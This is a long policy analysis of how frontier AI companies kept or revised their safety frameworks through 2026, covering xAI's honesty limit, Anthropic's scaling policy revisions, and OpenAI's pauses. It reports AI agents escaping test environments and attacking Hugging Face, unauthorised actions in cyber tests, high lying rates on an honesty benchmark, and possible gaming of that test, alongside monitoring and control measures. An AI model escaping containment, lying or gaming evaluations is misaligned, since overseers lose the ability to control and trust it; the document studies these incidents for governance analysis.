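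xAI made a promise that was much easier to check. In August 2025 it published a framework with a numerical limit, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time.

xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI might reasonably doubt that a test of honesty is informative about a tool for editing software. But it had written the limit only a week earlier and could have included an exception for such tools. Gallagher mentions no exception in the framework. If there was none, xAI broke its rule, and this is the clearest breach of the three.

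xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just within the limit. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have improved only the model's performance on this test.

xAI's framework had scored poorly with SaferAI, but because it included a precise number, outsiders could check it without any access to the company.

### When the promises became law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bans misleading statements about compliance. Gallagher considers the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation far too low to deter such large companies. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or roughly $1 million every 26 minutes. Several violations could add up to a larger fine, and an investigation also takes up a company's time and damages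 goodwill. But a developer that expected a month's delay to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars would have little financial reason to wait.

New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty on frontier developers, and the EU Code of Practice does so for companies that sign it. European officials may have more information than the public, because OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the framework it prepared under the Code.

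Because all three sets of rules leave most of a framework's contents to the company, a developer can limit its legal exposure by putting its stricter commitments in a separate document. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher reports that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards when a model reaches one. At the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy did require particular safeguards, and it committed Anthropic to pause if they weren't ready. California could therefore fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but not for breaking the stricter Responsible Scaling Policy.

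OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The second cyber tier in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, closely matches the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. But the Preparedness Framework lists misalignment safeguards at this level, while the safety mitigations section of the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose again under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, California would have a weaker case.

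There are reasonable arguments for keeping the documents separate. OpenAI wants its own framework to go beyond the law in places and to change as the science improves. A company that could be fined for missing ambitious goals would probably stop publishing them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best rules.

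Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either. In US accounting, an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI equivalent would need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the developers for work, and there may not be many of them.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

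When the Midas Project made its accusation in February, the California attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. Regulators became much more active after the attack on Hugging Face. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states' letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

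By early October, California had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. Duball also described reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his team was looking closely at Anthropic too (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, citing state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state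 wants civil penalties and a court order to remove the danger. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit suggests that a separate compliance document may protect a company less than it appears to. If a developer tells customers that it monitors its models closely and then doesn't, a state may be able to sue it for deception, even if the promise was voluntary. The Florida Attorney General had already used a consumer protection law against OpenAI in June over a wider set of harms, including minors' dependence on ChatGPT.

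States can also get promises from a company when it needs their cooperation. During OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, California negotiated concessions intended to make the company prioritise safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

By early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have found that a frontier developer had violated its safety framework, and no fine under SB 53 had become public. This is weak evidence that companies complied, because the law was less than a year old and investigators often keep their work confidential.

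### What an auditor or court could catch

A broken rule is the easiest failure for auditors to catch, as long as the rule is precise. In xAI's case, anyone could compare the published limit with the model's score. For Deep Think, an auditor could probably settle the factual questions within days, but would need Google's records of which model answered users' questions and when staff ran the tests.

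A court can order a company to produce such records, but the company may resist. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An auditor with permanent access would avoid much of the delay that such resistance causes, but the company would have to grant that access or a law would have to require it.

Narrow readings of a commitment are harder to deal with. An auditor could report that OpenAI's interpretation of its framework was doubtful, but couldn't force the company to adopt another. An audit limited to procedure might not find a problem, because OpenAI's staff had run the tests and the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results. A judge could rule on what the framework's wording meant. In contract cases, judges often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, but they might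 not treat a safety framework as a contract. Any ruling would probably come long after the model's release, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes beforehand.

Auditors and courts can do the least when a company rewrites its own rule. They could still object if the company changed the text after breaking the rule, or misled the public about which version applied. OpenAI came close to rewriting its rule when it used the GPT-5.3-Codex system card to explain what its framework was intended to mean and left the correction for a later version of the framework. An auditor could compare the dates of such explanations with launch dates to check whether a company tends to find ambiguities in a rule just as it becomes burdensome.

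Anthropic openly dropped its pause commitment. But an auditor who checked the company against the new policy a month later could have found full compliance without asking whether the old policy would have required a pause.

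## What Anthropic's scaling policy changed inside the company

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest insider account of what Anthropic's staff would have done without its Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but usually can't make that comparison. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He soon began pushing for a rewrite, and according to GovAI he led the work on version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026.

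Karnofsky therefore had reason to argue both that the policy had done some good and that it needed the changes he wanted. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so his family gains when the company does well. He wrote in a personal capacity, and outsiders can't check most of what he describes. His admissions of failure are more convincing than his case for rewriting the policy, because they embarrass his employer and sometimes him.

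### Safety levels and the promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's first scaling policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each level required. The term AI Safety Level (ASL) covered both. Since October 2024 it has covered only the precautions, which are a deployment standard that limits what users can get from a model and a security standard that protects the model from theft.

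The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic activated it in May 2025. According to Karnofsky, the company could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low, though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after research that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

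Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month. ASL-3 had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the public model than to steal it. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to start meeting it.

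The promise to pause followed from the policy's safety levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. To keep this commitment, Anthropic has to pause whenever its safeguards aren't ready.

The policy always had an exception, though. GovAI found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception into an escape clause that applied even if a careless rival was only about to pass a threshold.

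### Filters that needed the whole company

Karnofsky gives the policy most credit for making Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at the company developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. He says they prioritized this work largely because the policy created pressure to solve the problem.

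Once the filters existed, engineers had to run them on every relevant product without making it slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people involved reported to different managers and had other priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous.

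The policy gave teams a public goal that the company's leaders supported. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that could weaken the filters. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, some teams would have worked on the problem while others ignored it, and a single gap could have let attackers through.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says the report kept influencing staff after the launch. When someone proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

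This is some of the best evidence that a framework changed what a company did, but it depends on one person's judgement of what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI also installed misuse filters, but it had a framework too, so comparing the two companies can't show whether a developer without one would have done the same. Karnofsky isn't sure that the filters deserved so much effort. Anthropic might have prevented more harm by making its models somewhat harder to misuse on many subjects than by making them very hard to misuse on a few.

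### Guarding the model and neglecting the rest

The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky credits the policy with a concerted effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, much of it meant to stop people from copying a model's parameters. A main measure was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. If a model's parameters take up two terabytes and a thief can send out only ten gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take 200 days, which gives the company time to notice.

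Karnofsky considers the limit a reasonable bet. But he worries that by concentrating on a few measures like this one, Anthropic invested too little in ordinary security, meaning the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attack. He accepts some of the blame because he had urged companies to prioritize protecting model parameters.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to prevent even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier version of the standard without the limit on outgoing data.

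If Karnofsky is right, the framework reduced one risk partly by shifting effort away from others. A company can protect its models very well and still lose customer records through a careless supplier. He gives no figures for staff time or intrusions, so this remains an informed worry. But it shows why an auditor could find that Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard and still miss a downside of meeting it.

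### Pressure to find that models were harmless

Anthropic never defined its next two levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, in much detail, but staff understood that these levels would require protecting models against attackers backed by governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the thresholds for these levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

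Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He says he felt it himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

A public statement from the same period fits his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's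 potential for sabotage, which it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the announcement, it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

None of this proves that pressure changed a verdict. To check, an outsider would need access to Opus 4.6 and to the evidence that staff considered.

Anthropic relieved the pressure by making the consequences of an unwelcome finding less severe. It could instead have kept the consequences and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, much as the Gujarat trial took the choice of auditor away from the factories. Karnofsky objects that suitable reviewers are hard to find. They need deep expertise and no ties to Anthropic, but many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them.

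### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had used one set of rules to say what would make AI safe, assess its own risks and push its staff to act. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy separates these purposes, and the table shows what happened to the main commitments.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards weren't ready, with an escape clause | No general promise, but delays in two stated situations |
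| ASL-3 filters and security | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Security against governments | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Work on stated safety goals once AI can double the pace of progress |
| Overall risk | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
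| Future safeguards | Levels set out in advance | Non-binding goals in a public roadmap |

Anthropic makes only modest promises that hold regardless of what its rivals do. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, and describe how it monitors models that could sabotage important work. Stronger requirements now appear as recommendations for all frontier developers. For instance, once AI greatly speeds up AI research, each developer should make a "strong argument" that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will work towards these recommendations but can't commit to following them alone.

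GovAI points out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong requirements and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker requirements and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Two of the commitments about competitors still include a delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that dramatically speeds up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will hold back until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, but can't yet match their precautions itself. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily a delay.

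The first delay fits the theory of races, in which a developer with a long lead can be more cautious. But both delays require strong evidence about models that rivals may be keeping secret. Neither applies when several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless, which is also when the industry is most likely to be dangerous.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces distant requirements with goals that staff believe they can reach. One goal is to keep searchable records of all critical AI development, so that AI can scan them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says missing one would "reflect poorly" on the company. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will be enough to motivate staff. He thinks these were also the main reasons staff worked to meet the old policy, since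 nobody had ever dropped everything else to do so.

Risk reports cover more than earlier documents did. Anthropic must disclose when a model is dangerous, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also include unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already reported on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues over more than 60 pages that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It breaks the argument into eight claims and lists ways they could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. Critics can at least dispute a particular claim, which they couldn't do when a company announced only that a model had passed its tests.

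Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and deleted a note that Anthropic was assessing its models' ability to assist cyberattacks. GovAI found no explanation for these changes but suggests that Anthropic may think these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The company handles other harms under separate policies. Still, if Karnofsky is right about why the filters got priority, a framework without a threshold for hacking gives staff less reason to work on hacking risks than on biological ones.

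### Later versions and the first threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews, and in May, version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to mark where it has cut material from public risk reports, but lets it show the full text to fewer employees than before. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

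The threshold for automated research changed most. Version 3.0 of the policy set it at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's abilities, which is much harder than doubling the output per researcher. If a year's work normally multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year's work at the new pace would have to multiply it by 81.

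Version 3.4 added a requirement to the threshold that AI must be speeding up progress overall. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved progress, and AI tools doubled it again. The pace would be unchanged, so the threshold wouldn't be crossed, even though half of the progress came from AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process, and that a steady pace may stay steady. That reason is coherent, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross, and it came a week before the date on which the August risk report assessed the company's models.

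On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company had said a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the later one on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build.

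Anthropic's declaration that it had reached a threshold is a first test of Karnofsky's prediction that people would report danger more honestly once doing so no longer forced them to stop. Under the old policy, the declaration could have meant a long pause. But a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about something so important. The declaration may have come late, too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

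The timing also supports a less flattering reading, because Anthropic removed the requirement to pause about nine months before it reported reaching the kind of ability that might have triggered it. Karnofsky had wanted the change made early because he thought dropping the requirement at the last moment would send a much worse signal to other companies.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He and METR wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards, test rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal included an escape clause, but METR expected a company that used it to tell its staff, board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

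Other people at Anthropic gave a different impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from government-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that the company would never change them.

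Drake Thomas, another employee, supports version 3.0 but concedes that Anthropic's early text and many of its employees presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accuses the company of using those commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas accepts that the commitments played some part in recruitment but disagrees about regulation, because he thinks the aim was to make binding rules more likely.

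The timing reflects badly on Anthropic. According to Thomas, many employees could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. In May, the company published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Dropping that commitment was still under discussion, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But people who joined or defended the company during 2025 would have wanted to know that its staff were considering it.

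Karnofsky has asked for specific examples of people who made important decisions because of the pause commitment, and says he has seen few. Habryka's conversations are evidence that employees used the commitment to answer criticism, but they don't show how many people took a job or held back from campaigning because of it.

The policy's wording always allowed for changes, but a promise that the company can revise at any time still creates expectations, and Anthropic gained support from them. LessWrong commenter aysja argued, and Mowshowitz agreed, that readers couldn't have been expected to see removing the central condition as the natural growth of a "living document". Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, and it separates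 whether Anthropic misled people from whether the new policy is safer.

### Whether a pause would have helped

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that one company can't solve a collective action problem. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Because the evidence of danger is still unclear, he expects that policymakers would think the company was raising a false alarm and that investors and recruits would go elsewhere.

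If he is right about those rivals and at least one of them wants to race, the new promises will rarely take effect either, because they apply only when every competitor is careful. The recommendations for the whole industry would then depend almost entirely on governments.

Critics reply that a developer that keeps pace with a reckless competitor becomes reckless too, whatever its intentions. This objection is strongest if every developer adds to a shared risk, as in Gan's model. It is weaker if the danger comes mostly from whichever developer reaches the technology first, because a careful company that drops out can no longer be that developer.

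A second objection is that Anthropic helped create the political conditions it complains about. I.M.J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the company should have told the public that a pause was possible and desirable. GovAI agrees that Anthropic, by its own logic, should have campaigned harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in October to make a policy proposal on the speed of AI research. In November its chief executive set out principles for legislation and announced a delay and a pause in general releases (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

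GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they noted that the company hadn't weakened any safeguard then in use. They also preferred an open change to keeping the promise and relying on its escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a motive to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot.

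They still feared that other developers would copy the retreat but not the new reports. This is plausible because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, though a company that weakens its own policy may have planned to do so anyway. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that stops work at Anthropic, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

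### Who checks Anthropic's reports

Version 3.0 relies on transparency to achieve some of what the old promise was meant to, but GovAI observes that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". In its roadmap, for example, Anthropic set a goal in February of finding more ways past its weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it succeeded on 6 October, almost three months early. The result may be sound, but Anthropic chose the target, built the automated system that met it and made the comparison itself.

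Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. In November, Anthropic said that the company had crossed this threshold but its newest model had not. It could therefore argue that it still doesn't need a review unless the trust requests one.

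In practice, Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than its policy requires. METR staff reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning better than its facts.

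METR got much wider access for a second project but could publish less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell from them which reason mattered more.

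## Pauses, delays and restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI had a framework that required it to halt development at the Critical threshold, while Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Comparing the two decisions gives some idea of whether written commitments make companies slow down and how much slowing down achieves.

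### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then checked each project before letting it resume.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the conclusion followed a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company announced the finding the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

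On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other projects involving Astra.

OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work more strictly, so that a model that broke out of one system couldn't reach the internet or other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems for investigation. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity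 unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for a model that can plan an attack by itself.

The largest run restarted on 28 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and had turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough to release Astra and promised to do so soon. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a released version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

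Under the launch plan, most users would get a restricted model. OpenAI would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then widen access for defenders. It had also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get around its rules, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Software would also monitor Astra and stop unauthorised actions.

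OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its one specific figure was for monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also warned, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that false alarms could interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

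Around 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, OpenAI's agents again escaped a supposedly secure test environment, despite the new security measures. The company paused training a second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

### Why OpenAI paused

The framework best explains the restrictions on Astra. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI applied stricter controls as soon as it couldn't rule out that level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Without a written threshold, managers could more easily have waited for firmer evidence.

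But the threshold can't explain the first stoppage, which came straight after the attack on Hugging Face. It probably didn't start the two-week training pause either. OpenAI described that pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, though early test results may already have worried staff. In September, OpenAI dated the pause to "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident".

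The company was less direct with reporters in August, telling them the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it said the attack had shown that better security was urgent. It also cited the framework's rule on Critical models. It was facing questions from state attorneys general about the attack, which gave it some reason to present the changes as part of a longer plan. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

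The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of other factors. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" within weeks. The letter may have influenced the decision as well as the language, since a developer depends on staff it can't easily replace. But it appeared so close to the attack and the Astra tests that the timing can't show whether it affected the decision.

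The government seems to have played a smaller part. OpenAI told the administration about Astra's delay voluntarily, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That suggests officials didn't order the delay, though OpenAI may have hoped to forestall an order. This matters because a restriction made at the government's request is no evidence that a company would restrain itself.

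The attack most likely led to the general halt, while the framework determined how OpenAI treated Astra. A company with no framework would probably still have secured its test systems after such an attack. Without the attack, OpenAI might have restricted Astra after testing it and continued its other training.

OpenAI also may not have fully kept its pause commitment, since it continued some Astra training and testing under the stricter controls. It could argue that those runs already had the necessary safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

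### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models under test may lack the safeguards that customers' versions have, so these results don't directly contradict Anthropic, but they show why a developer would want safeguards in its own laboratories too.

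Anthropic's position then changed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data.

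In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Models already on sale stayed available, but Amodei said Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

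Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require any of this. Under the policy, Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations, both of which depend on strong evidence about competitors, and Amodei gave different reasons. So a company's leaders can slow down without a rule requiring it. They can also end the delay whenever they like, though Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. A third pointed to the staff transfers as a separate burden. The first doubt is reasonable, because outsiders can't tell whether managers planned a gap between two large training runs months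 ago or chose it for safety. Anthropic's original schedule and computing records would settle the question.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed on 19 November and announced the training delay 11 days later. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Under Hermle and Leicht's theory that investors won't tolerate costly safety measures, the shares should have fallen. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company little.

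### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. That measures what the company risks, whereas the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, asked how much later the world would get dangerous AI.

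*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that starting one pretraining run six weeks late would delay future AI milestones by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters based this estimate on their computer model of AI progress, which projects milestone dates and in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

The crucial assumption is that research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments and find better training methods, with help from existing models. When the large run starts in January, it will include six more weeks of improvements than a November run would have. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers if it had arrived on time.

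Rough arithmetic shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about 42 × 0.06, or 2.5 days. The 6 percent is invented to match the group's result, but it illustrates why a long delay to one model can delay everything that follows by much less.

If the delayed model were the first dangerous one and no rival produced one sooner, its dangers could arrive up to six weeks late. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low even without that scenario.

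Anthropic's other new measure may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both waits, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

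| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
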